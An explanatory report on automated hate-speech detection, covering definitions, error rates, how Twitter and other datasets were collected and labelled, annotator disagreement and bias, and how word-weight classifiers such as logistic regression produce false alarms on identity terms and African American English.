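# Automated detection of hateful and discriminatory posts, and its false alarms on identity words and dialect

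## The task and its basic terms

Automated hate speech detection uses software to find written posts that attack or demean people for belonging to a group. The input is a short text, such as a tweet, a comment under a news article or a line of chat. The output is a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or a number, usually between 0 and 1, that somebody must then convert into a label. The software normally receives only the text, with no information about who wrote the post, whom the writer was addressing or what came earlier in the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit will close on 31 December 2026, and adds that most classifiers of the same period shared it.

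Platforms use such software because their users post far more than any staff could read. On YouTube, according to Google's *Featured policies*, automated systems flag possible violations, human reviewers check them, and the reviewers' decisions are used to train the systems further. News publishers want to keep their comment sections open without paying people to read every comment. Many had closed theirs by the time Google launched Perspective API, according to its launch post, *When computers learn to swear*. Researchers use the same software to count hostile posts in collections of millions, and developers of language models use it to remove abusive text from their training data. A mistake may therefore take down someone's post or enter a published figure without anyone seeing the post.

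### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Hate speech* is language that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. *Offensive language* is rude or vulgar language that need not attack anyone for belonging to a group. *Toxicity*, a broader label that Perspective API made common, is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

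| Invented post | Hate speech? | Offensive language? | Toxic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No landlord in this town should rent to Muslims." | Yes | No rude or vulgar word in it | Probably, since Muslim readers may well leave |
| "The fucking bus is late again." | No | Yes | Doubtful, since other passengers may simply agree |
| "Only an idiot would write that. Go and bore some other forum." | No | Yes | Yes |

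If a researcher uses a toxicity tool to measure how much hate speech a forum contains, the count will include the post about the idiot, although its writer attacks nobody for belonging to a group. The tool may miss the post about landlords if it relies on rude wording, because that post is polite. These two errors do not cancel out, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that a forum of rude football fans contains more hate speech than a forum of polite segregationists.

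Whether a post is hate speech depends on whom it attacks and for what, while whether it is toxic depends on what its readers are likely to do next, which can differ from one reader to another. Hartmann and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can assume a toxicity tool measures hate speech, and they object most to research that substitutes one for the other without mentioning it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for insult, profanity, threat and "identity attack". The last is closer to hate speech, and some researchers use it as a proxy, but it is not a direct measure. A hate speech detector would also be a poor measure of rudeness, because a good one should ignore posts that are rude but not hateful.

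### Whose definition?

The definition of hate speech given above is a working one. The United Nations notes in *Understanding hate speech* that international human rights law contains no universal definition. The UN's own definition is broad. It covers pejorative or discriminatory language about people on the basis of who they are, and its list of characteristics ends with an open "other identity factor". The prohibition in international law is narrower and applies to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

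Criminal law tends to be narrower too. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list omits sex and sexual orientation, so a viciously sexist post can fall outside this minimum. Member states may also limit punishment to conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, defines hate speech broadly and then sorts it by severity. Its *Combat Hate Speech* distinguishes hate speech that belongs under criminal law from hate speech that belongs under civil or administrative law, and both from offensive or harmful expression that is too mild for the law to restrict.

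American law has no separate category for hate speech. *The First Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) does not include it among the kinds of speech that the government may regulate for their content, such as incitement, true threats, fighting words and defamation. The Slants, an Asian-American rock band, took a slur for Asian people as their name in order to reclaim it, and the trademark office refused to register it. The office's test excluded any name that a substantial part of the group would find objectionable, even if the applicant belonged to the group or had good intentions, and the examiner relied partly on dictionaries. The test resembled a text-only classifier in that it disregarded who was using the word. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017, opinion on FindLaw), the Supreme Court struck down the provision behind the refusal because the government may not ban speech for expressing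 ideas that offend.

Platforms are private companies that set their own rules, so a post can break one platform's rules but not another's. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, over a list of protected characteristics. Meta would ordinarily allow "Islam makes no sense", which criticizes a belief, but not "Muslims are stupid", which attacks people. Meta protects age only in combination with another protected characteristic, whereas YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists age by itself, along with veteran status, immigration status and victims of major violent events. "Veterans are parasites" would therefore break YouTube's rule but not Meta's, unless the writer also brought in a characteristic Meta protects, such as race or sex. *Standing up to hate* explains that YouTube handles attacks on identifiable individuals under a separate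 harassment policy.

Platforms also change their rules. Meta once listed comparisons of women to household objects among its banned attacks but has since removed that line. A classifier trained on posts judged under the old wording would still flag such comparisons, and whether that counts as an error depends on which version of the policy the evaluator uses.

### From a post to a decision

A *classifier* is a program that assigns items to categories. The classifiers in this report learn to do this from *training data*, a collection of posts that people have already categorized. These people are called *annotators*, and the category they give a post is its *label*. The classifier learns which wordings tend to occur with each label across thousands of posts, and uses those associations to classify new posts.

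A classifier usually gives a new post a *score*. Google described Perspective API's score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic, and other classifiers' scores can generally be understood the same way. The writer's intention affects the score only so far as it shows in the wording.

To act on a score, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which a post is flagged. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation of a comment system for publishers, gives a default of 0.8. A commenter whose draft scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, it goes to a moderator instead of appearing on the page. The documentation also writes the threshold as 80% and says moderators see a "Toxic Probability Score". These labels are easy to misread. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective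 API's score corresponds neither to how severe a comment is nor to how many annotators would object to it, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a comment is twice as bad as one scored 0.4. Whoever sets the threshold has to test it on the comments at hand to see which ones it flags.

### Counting the errors

Finding that out requires posts whose correct labels are known. In an invented example, annotators have labelled 10 of 100 posts hateful and 90 harmless. "Harmless" means only that the post is not hate speech, so the complaint about the bus is among the 90. A classifier with a fixed threshold then labels all 100 posts.

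| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless posts | 9 (false positives) | 81 (true negatives) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A table like this is a *confusion matrix*. "Positive" just means flagged. Four rates come out of it:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags: 9 / 90, or 10%.
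- The *false negative rate* is the share of hateful posts that it misses: 2 / 10, or 20%.
- *Recall* is the share of hateful posts that it catches: 8 / 10, or 80%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 8 / 17, or about 47%.

The classifier flags only one harmless post in ten, yet more than half of the posts it flags are harmless, because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones nine to one. Precision is even lower when hateful posts are rarer. With the same two error rates and one hateful post in every hundred, a batch of 10,000 posts would yield 80 correct flags and 990 false alarms, a precision of about 7%.

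Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure here for the same reason. The classifier in the table is 89% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that at a higher threshold the classifier catches 5 of the 10 hateful posts and wrongly flags 3 of the 90 harmless ones. The false positive rate falls to about 3% and precision rises to 63%, but the classifier now misses half of the hateful posts.

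All of these figures are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If an annotator marked a harmless post as hateful and the classifier also flags it, the post counts as a success in the table. A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes can therefore score very well on a test labeled by the same annotators.

### Two harmless sentences

An *identity term* is a word that names a social group, such as "woman", "Muslim", "gay" or "black". Such words appear in both harmless and abusive posts. If the word "gay" appears mostly in abusive posts in a classifier's training data, the classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. It may then flag a harmless post, such as this invented one: "My wife and I are the only gay couple on our street, and the neighbours brought cake." This error is called an *identity-term false positive*.

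The post "My brother be working late Fridays, so we finna eat without him" is written in *African American English* (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, though not all of them speak it and some other people do. "Be working" means that the brother regularly works late, and "finna" means "about to". The post insults nobody and names no social group. In newspaper English, it would read "My brother usually works late on Fridays, so we're about to eat without him." If a classifier gives the first version a higher score than the second, the dialect must account for the difference, because the message is the same.

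Neither problem would show up in the rates in the table. The false positive rate would be 10% whether all nine false positives were posts like these two or none were. Detecting the difference requires measures that compare groups of posts.

### What each error costs

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call false positives over-moderation and false negatives under-moderation. A false positive harms the person who wrote the comment. In a system like Coral's, that person has to reword an innocent comment or wait for a moderator. On a platform that removes posts, the comment may be deleted, and penalties can accumulate. YouTube usually begins with a warning, but it may terminate a channel after three strikes within 90 days. A single chance error does little harm, but people whose ordinary vocabulary triggers the classifier run the same risk with every post and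 depend on a reviewer to notice each mistake. Some will write less or avoid mentioning their identity.

A false negative harms the person under attack, who has to read the post. Detectors are more likely to miss hateful posts that contain no slurs. *Implicit hate* is hateful meaning conveyed through stereotype, irony or code, without slurs or open abuse, as in the invented post "Funny how bikes started going missing once *those* families moved in." The families it targets can easily understand the message, and if such posts stay up, they may stop feeling safe on the platform or leave it.

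The relative weight of false positives and missed abuse depends on what happens to a flagged post. A publisher whose software only asks commenters to reconsider can tolerate more false positives than a platform that deletes posts without review. But both errors often harm the same people. For example, the word "gay" appears in gay users' posts about themselves and in posts that abuse them. If the classifier treats the word as a sign of abuse, a moderator who lowers the threshold to catch more abuse will also hold back more posts by gay users.

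## How posts are collected and labelled

Whether the word "gay" turns up mostly in abusive training posts depends on which posts somebody chose to collect and on how annotators labelled them. Collecting them is hard because hateful posts are rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. At 0.1%, a team that wanted 1,000 examples would have to label about a million randomly chosen tweets. Dataset builders go looking for hateful posts instead, usually in these steps:

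1. They search for posts that are likely to be hateful, by keyword, by user or by forum.
2. They draw a sample from the results, since a search can return millions of posts.
3. They write instructions that define each label.
4. Several annotators, often workers on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or CrowdFlower, label each post separately.
5. The label that most annotators chose becomes the post's label. If no label has a majority, the builders drop the post or ask an expert.

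A classifier usually learns only from the text of each post and its final label. This data doesn't show whether a pattern is typical of hate speech or results from the search terms used to collect the posts, or whether annotators chose a label unanimously or by three votes to two.

### Three Twitter datasets

Research in this field often uses three sets of English tweets. For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy looked for racist and sexist tweets. They searched Twitter by hand for common slurs, noted which other terms and users recurred, then chose 17 search terms and used them to collect 136,052 tweets over two months. Some of the terms are hostile, such as "feminazi". Others name a subject that attracts hostility, such as "immigrant", "gamergate" or "MKR", the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show whose female contestants drew sexist tweets.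 Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of the tweets themselves, and a gender studies student reviewed their labels. After this review, 3,383 tweets were labelled sexist (20.0%), 1,972 racist (11.7%) and 11,559 neither (68.3%).

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for those terms and found 33,458 users, who had posted 85.4 million tweets. From those tweets, they drew about 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term. At least three CrowdFlower workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the team used the majority label. The paper reports 24,802 labelled tweets, but the file that other researchers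 use has 24,783. *AngryBERT* (2021), which presents a later classifier, reports that this file contains 1,430 tweets of hate speech (5.8%), 19,190 offensive tweets (77.4%) and 4,163 that are neither (16.8%).

A search for Hatebase's supposed hate terms found hate speech in only about one tweet in 17. Some entries, such as "bird" and "charlie", are rarely slurs, and people use many of the others when they quote rap lyrics or talk to friends. The harmless tweets in the set all contain a Hatebase term too, so a classifier trained on it gets no examples of ordinary tweets without one, such as a complaint about a late bus.

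Founta and colleagues tried to stay closer to what people post. They collected 32 million tweets from a public feed of 1% of Twitter's traffic between 30 March and 9 April 2017. To a mostly random sample they added "boosted" tweets, which had to contain at least one offensive word and get a strongly negative score from a program that estimates the mood of a text. The paper describes a version with 70,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets. When the team compared equal numbers of each, abusive and hateful labels made up about 4% of the judgments on random tweets and almost half of those on boosted ones. Five CrowdFlower workers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

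The version in common use is a later, larger release of 99,996 tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), which introduces a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, counts 4,965 hateful tweets in it (5.0%), 27,150 abusive (27.2%), 14,030 spam (14.0%) and 53,851 normal (53.9%). About a tenth of the release consists of retweets or the tweets they repeat. *AngryBERT* removes these, leaving 89,990 tweets. This shrinks the normal class by 840 tweets, or under 2%, and the abusive class by 7,918, or 29%. Popular abusive tweets therefore count many times in the full release. Anyone who splits it at random into training and test data will test the classifier partly on tweets it was trained on.

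### Topic bias and author bias

Abuse that contains no abusive words ought to be hard for a simple classifier to detect. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six datasets and found that the classifier generally scored lower when fewer of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. The exception was Waseem and Hovy's set, where the classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 although only 44% of the abusive tweets contained such a word. (F1 combines precision and recall; here it is averaged over the abusive and harmless classes.) It scored only 70.4 on a set of Facebook posts where the share was 33%.

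To find out what the classifier was picking up, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs in abusive tweets than it would if word and label were unrelated. In Founta and colleagues' data, the top ten were all swear words, insults and forms of the n-word. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. This is *topic bias*, in which a subject is treated as a sign of abuse because the abuse in the dataset happens to be about that subject.

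Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found at most 5% to be abusive. In another experiment, deleting 25 topic words from the data lowered the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7, and deleting the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3. The search terms had become clues to whether a tweet was abusive. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones, which reflects how people used those phrases during two particular months.

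The same dataset also has *author bias*. By Wiegand and colleagues' count, one account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99%. They attribute more than 70% of the sexist tweets to two accounts. Their table gives these accounts 1,320 and 948 sexist tweets, which is 67% of the 3,383 in the original dataset, so the higher figure probably refers to a copy from which some tweets had disappeared. On either figure, a classifier can do well by recognising three people's writing styles and favourite topics. Two research teams had reported better results after adding information about authors to their classifiers, but both had tested only on this dataset, where knowing the author is almost enough to tell whether a tweet is racist.

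A classifier can score much lower on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 60.9 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, about 20 points below its score on Waseem and Hovy's. The one trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets lost less than three points on Wikipedia comments, scoring 84.7 instead of 87.3.

Boosted random sampling also has a drawback. Three quarters of the abusive tweets in Founta and colleagues' set contain an abusive word, so a classifier trained on it gets few examples of the politely worded bigotry that a search by topic finds. Wiegand and colleagues leave open whether most abuse on Twitter is that explicit or whether annotators notice explicit abuse more easily. They also point out that the link earlier researchers found between identity terms and abusive labels is only one case of a much wider problem.

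### Later datasets

*Civil Comments*, a later dataset, was collected without searching for abuse. It consists of comments posted on English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had annotators rate 1,804,875 of these comments for toxicity and label 450,000 of them by the groups they mentioned. Annotators judged 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. This kind of imbalance can therefore arise without a keyword search, though part of it may come from the annotators rather than the comments.

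In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) took more than a third of the 44,671 posts in the *Social Bias Inference Corpus* from the three Twitter datasets, so the corpus also contains whatever the original search terms brought in. The other posts came from offensive joke forums, a collection of subtle slights, and sites such as the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. The labelling was new. Annotators named the group that a post targeted and wrote out the stereotype it implied.

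In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) searched Twitter and Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, for terms from several lexicons. They asked annotators to highlight the words that justified each hateful or offensive label. Of the Gab posts, 47% are labelled hateful, compared with only 8% of the tweets, so a classifier can learn to treat any habit of speech typical of Gab as a shortcut for detecting hate.

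Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, also deliberately included harmless posts about identity groups in their *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus. They estimated how likely each comment was to mention an identity group and how hateful it was, then sorted the comments into five bins. They drew heavily from the two most hateful bins, but also from the bin of friendly-seeming comments that mentioned a group, where they expected counterspeech and expressions of pride. Every comment had some chance of selection, so users of the corpus can weight the sample back towards the original mix.

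The sexism dataset *EDOS* combines six ways of finding posts. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, drew 10,000 entries each from Gab and from Reddit forums with a record of hostility to women. Some contained a sexist keyword, some were drawn in equal numbers from each tenth of Perspective API's score range, and some were entries on which Perspective API and the team's own classifier sharply disagreed. Seven in ten entries were selected using Perspective API scores, so posts that it tends to overlook may be scarce, although the equal draws and the disagreements make this less likely. Other dataset builders have people write posts that fool a classifier or, as with ToxiGen, generate posts with a language model, instead of searching for existing ones.

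| Dataset | Posts | How the builders found them | Labels | Form of release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | 17 search terms | Sexist 20.0%, racist 11.7%, neither 68.3% | Tweet IDs only |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,783 tweets | Hatebase terms | Hate speech 5.8%, offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8% | Full text |
| Founta and colleagues, later release | 99,996 tweets | Random sample plus boosted tweets | Hateful 5.0%, abusive 27.2%, spam 14.0%, normal 53.9% | IDs public, text on request |
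| Civil Comments | 1,804,875 news-site comments | No search for abuse | Toxic 8.0% | Full text |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 44,671 posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites | Earlier datasets and offensive forums | Offensive in 44.8% of judgments | Full text |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab | Several lexicons | Hateful 29.5%, offensive 27.2%, normal 38.8%, undecided 4.6% | Full text |
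| Measuring Hate Speech | 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | Five bins by predicted hatefulness and mention of a group | A continuous score instead of classes | Full text |
| EDOS | 20,000 entries from Reddit and Gab | Six methods | Sexist 24%, not sexist 76% | Full text |

The percentages mostly reflect how the builders searched for posts. Only the 8% in Civil Comments gives an idea of how common such posts were at the source. The datasets also define their classes differently. A tweet labelled "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' data may contain only swearing, which Davidson and colleagues' annotators would have labelled "offensive" and Waseem and Hovy would have labelled "neither".

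### What researchers can still obtain

X, formerly Twitter, restricts access to its data. This matters most for datasets that provide tweet IDs instead of text, because researchers have to fetch the text from the platform. They cannot fetch a tweet that its author has deleted or the platform has removed.

Waseem and Hovy released only tweet IDs, so later copies of their dataset lack tweets that are no longer available, and the losses have been very uneven. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) could still retrieve 16,202 of the 16,907 tweets, including 1,939 racist ones. Many researchers use a version that combines the set with a smaller follow-up by Waseem. The copy of that version used for *AngryBERT* had 1,923 racist tweets, while the copy in *Hate Content Detection via Novel Pre-Processing Sequencing and Ensemble Methods* (2024) has 82, along with 3,332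 sexist tweets. One account wrote nearly all the racist tweets, so its disappearance would be enough to explain the difference. Two papers can therefore report results on what looks like the same dataset even though one of them trained its classifier on very few racist tweets.

The tweets Founta and colleagues collected have also disappeared unevenly. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports that a repeat download recovered 55% of the non-abusive tweets but only 38% of the abusive and hateful ones. Founta's team has made the texts available in *Restricted Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020). Researchers can request access if they promise not to identify users, not to share the file and to cite the paper.

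The other six datasets contain the text itself, so they don't shrink when users delete posts. For example, *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of language models, uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

### Agreement and instructions

Builders usually report how often annotators agreed, but when hateful posts are rare, raw percentages mislead in the same way as overall accuracy. Two annotators who each called 5% of posts hateful at random, without reading them, would still agree on about 90% of posts. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

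κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha (α) works on the same principle and can handle any number of annotators. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, annotators agreed 94% of the time both on whether a post was lewd and on whether its writer belonged to the group it mentioned, but alpha was 0.62 for lewdness and only 0.17 for group membership. The second figure was lower because so few posts seemed to come from group members that annotators could agree simply by answering "no".

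These annotators reached an alpha of 0.51 on whether a post was offensive, and the figure for HateXplain was 0.46. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues contrast their own average of 0.45 with the 0.22 that Ross and colleagues had measured earlier. Davidson and colleagues report 92%, but CrowdFlower supplied that score, and it is not comparable with an alpha. Waseem and Hovy's kappa of 0.84 is much higher than any of the alphas, but it compares their labels with those of a reviewer who was checking them, and people who check existing labels probably disagree less than people who label posts from scratch. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. For example, Waseem and Hovy labelled as sexist a tweet that told a contestant called Kat that the others had fought hard too, because it singled out a woman. The reviewer read it as a remark about the competition.

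Some disagreement comes from the instructions given to annotators. Under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, a sexist or racial slur is enough by itself to make a tweet count as racist or sexist. Davidson and colleagues instead told their workers that a word, however offensive, does not necessarily make a tweet hate speech, and that context matters. If a Black user greets a friend with a *reclaimed slur*, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, the tweet is racist under the first rule but quite possibly not under the second. Waseem and Hovy also count criticism of a minority "without a well founded argument", so annotators must judge the quality of an argument as well as its hostility.

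The number of labels also affects how often workers agree. Founta and colleagues first offered seven, including "offensive", "abusive", "aggressive" and "cyberbullying". When 10 to 20 workers labelled each of 88 inappropriate tweets, they seldom agreed on which labels applied. The team dropped "cyberbullying", merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive", and had workers label its trial set of 300 tweets again. At least four of five workers now agreed on almost 70% of the tweets, though the team acknowledges that this was partly because the task had become easier. In the full run of 80,000 tweets, the share was 56%.

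Even so, the final labels are not consistent. *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020) reports 758 tweets in Founta and colleagues' data that were labelled "abusive" although the tweet closest in wording was labelled "normal". Davidson and colleagues found clear mistakes in their own data. One tweet asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", then the name of an American football team. Workers labelled it hate speech, probably because they were hurrying and saw the slur but missed the protest.

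### Who the annotators are

The result of a majority vote also depends on who the annotators are. Founta and colleagues' workers came from 114 countries, with 48% from Venezuela and 10% from the United States, and two thirds were men. Many were presumably judging English slang from a country they had never lived in. The workers for the Social Bias Inference Corpus lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% were White and 4% Black. If every worker had labelled the same number of posts, Black workers would have been a majority of the three annotators on only about one post in 200.

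*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how far annotators' beliefs and identities affect their ratings. In the first of two studies, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views without swearing, five were harmless and written in AAE, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody. The participants also answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures, for example, whether someone denies that racial inequality exists.

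Participants who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (on a range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation). More conservative participants also tended to rate them as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. People who thought that hate speech does serious harm tended to rate them as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

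The effects were far weaker for the AAE posts. People with more racist beliefs rated them as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about a third for the anti-Black posts. No belief or identity significantly affected how offensive people found these posts. Black and White participants did not differ significantly either, though the researchers had expected them to. The study also used only five AAE posts, so it is weak evidence about the dialect as a whole.

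In the second study, which was closer to ordinary dataset building, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Unlike in the first study, some posts contained slurs or swearing. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the gap was wider for posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The two studies give strong evidence that beliefs affect how people label anti-Black posts, and weaker evidence that they affect how people label AAE posts, where much may depend on particular words.

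Such differences may carry over into software. On the anti-Black posts, Perspective API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of the other annotators. The gap between the two correlations fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers describe this part of the study as a pilot.

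### Disagreement as error and as information

Most dataset builders treat disagreement between annotators as error. They assume that each post has a correct label under the instructions, that individual annotators sometimes miss it, and that a vote corrects their mistakes. The misread protest against the "redskins" name supports this view, as do near-identical tweets with opposite labels. Kirk and colleagues took this view furthest. They wanted annotators to apply detailed guidelines and set their own opinions aside, so they trained 19 women, had three of them label each entry, and sent every split decision on whether an entry was sexist to an expert. This approach makes sense for a platform that has to enforce one written policy on everybody.

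But voting only cancels errors that differ between annotators. If most of them misread a word in the same way, more votes make the wrong label look more certain. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues note that detailed definitions have not prevented this, since labels in some datasets that used them still correlate with dialect. They consider a majority label inadequate, and want dataset builders to report annotators' backgrounds and attitudes, and classifiers to predict how judgments vary between people or groups. Civil Comments makes some of this possible because it records the share of annotators, sometimes ten or more, who called each comment toxic.

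Kennedy and colleagues found a way to keep some disagreement and discard the rest. Their 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about each comment, for example whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised people and whether it called for violence. A statistical model then estimated how hateful each comment was and how strict each annotator was, both at once:

log(probability of answer k / probability of answer k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

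Here k − 1 is the next milder answer to the same question. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ reflects how extreme the question is, and τ is the size of the step between the two answers. α, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, is higher for annotators who need a more hateful comment before choosing the harsher answer. If two annotators' α values differ by 1, their odds of choosing the harsher answer differ by a factor of about 2.7. To put all annotators on the same scale, the team had each one label six comments from a shared reference set along with 20 others.

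Two annotators can then disagree about a comment without either being wrong, as long as each is consistently strict or lenient. The team removed annotators whose answers followed no consistent pattern. Its model represents each annotator's strictness with a single number, which assumes that a person is equally strict about everything. The results of Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, because the people who were most lenient towards anti-Black posts were, if anything, slightly harsher on AAE.

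Mathew and colleagues left out 919 HateXplain posts on which all three annotators had chosen different labels, and Davidson and colleagues dropped tweets without a majority label. These posts are likely to be among the hardest to classify, and moderators can't leave them out, so a classifier tested on the remaining posts will probably look more accurate than it would be in use.

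## How a classifier learns from labelled posts

A classifier scores posts using numbers that are set during training. The training program starts with arbitrary numbers, uses them to score posts that already have labels, and adjusts them whenever a score doesn't match the label. The numbers stay fixed after training. Older classifiers usually keep one number for each word, so "gay" counts the same in an insult as in the harmless post "My wife and I are the only gay couple on our street, and the neighbours brought cake." Most newer classifiers are *transformers*, neural networks in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so "gay" can count differently in the two posts.

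### One weight per word

*Logistic regression* on word counts adds up a weight for each word in the post, then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word in the vocabulary occurs in the post, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a starting value that is the same for every post. A positive weight makes the label "hateful" more likely. Suppose training has produced the following invented weights and given every other word in the post a weight of 0.

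| Term | Contribution to z |
| --- | --- |
| Starting value b | −1.0 |
| "gay" | +2.1 |
| "wife" | −0.2 |
| "neighbours" | −0.3 |
| "cake" | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.2 |

The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags the post. Without the word "gay", the sum would be −1.9 and the score 0.13.

The weight of 2.1 comes from the training posts. The training program looks for weights that keep the *cross-entropy loss* low. For a post labelled hateful, this loss is −ln(score). For a post labelled harmless, it is −ln(1 − score). If annotators labelled the couple's post harmless, its loss is −ln(0.45), or 0.80. At a score of 0.13 the loss would be only 0.14, and at 0.99 it would be 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. To reduce the loss, the program changes the weight of each word in the post:

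change in weight = learning rate × (label − score) × word count

The label is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless, and the learning rate is a small number that keeps each change to the weights small. At a learning rate of 0.1, the couple's post lowers the weight of "gay" from 2.1 to 2.045. The weight of "cake" falls by the same amount, since the formula can't isolate which word caused the error. The next hateful post that contains "gay" raises that word's weight again.

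These pushes eventually balance. In a classifier that only registers whether a word is present, they balance when the average score of all training posts containing "gay" equals the share of those posts that annotators labelled hateful. (This is approximate for most classifiers, because they also have a penalty on large weights.) Other words can account for part of that share. If every hateful post containing "gay" also contained a slur, the classifier could put most of the weight on the slur. It would have to put the weight on "gay" if many of those posts had no other distinctive word.

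Word counts also ignore word order. "Muslims are welcome here, racists are not" and "Racists are welcome here, Muslims are not" contain the same words, so they get the same score whatever the weights are. Counting three-word sequences fixes this, because only the second post contains "Muslims are not". But most three-word sequences are rare, and a weight learned from only two or three training posts is unreliable.

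### A word-weight classifier on real tweets

Davidson and colleagues gave their classifier sequences of one, two and three words, after cutting each word down to its stem so that "neighbour" and "neighbours" counted as one. They weighted the sequences by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to sequences that occur in few tweets. They also included sequences of parts of speech, readability and sentiment scores, the length of the tweet, and counts of hashtags, mentions, retweets and links. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which both add up weights, did best of the five types of classifier they tried. They chose logistic regression and trained one model for each of their three classes: hate speech, offensive and neither. Each tweet got the label whose model gave the highest score.

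Overall precision was 0.91, recall 0.90 and F1 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. The classifier put the remaining 39% of hate speech into the two milder classes, most of it into "offensive". It also labelled about 5% of offensive tweets and 2% of harmless ones as hate speech. The dataset has 13 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones, so with the class sizes in the released file, these rates give roughly 870 correct hate labels and more than 1,000 wrong ones, about 960 of them on offensive tweets. The poor results on hate speech barely lower the overall scores because hate speech is so rare in the dataset.

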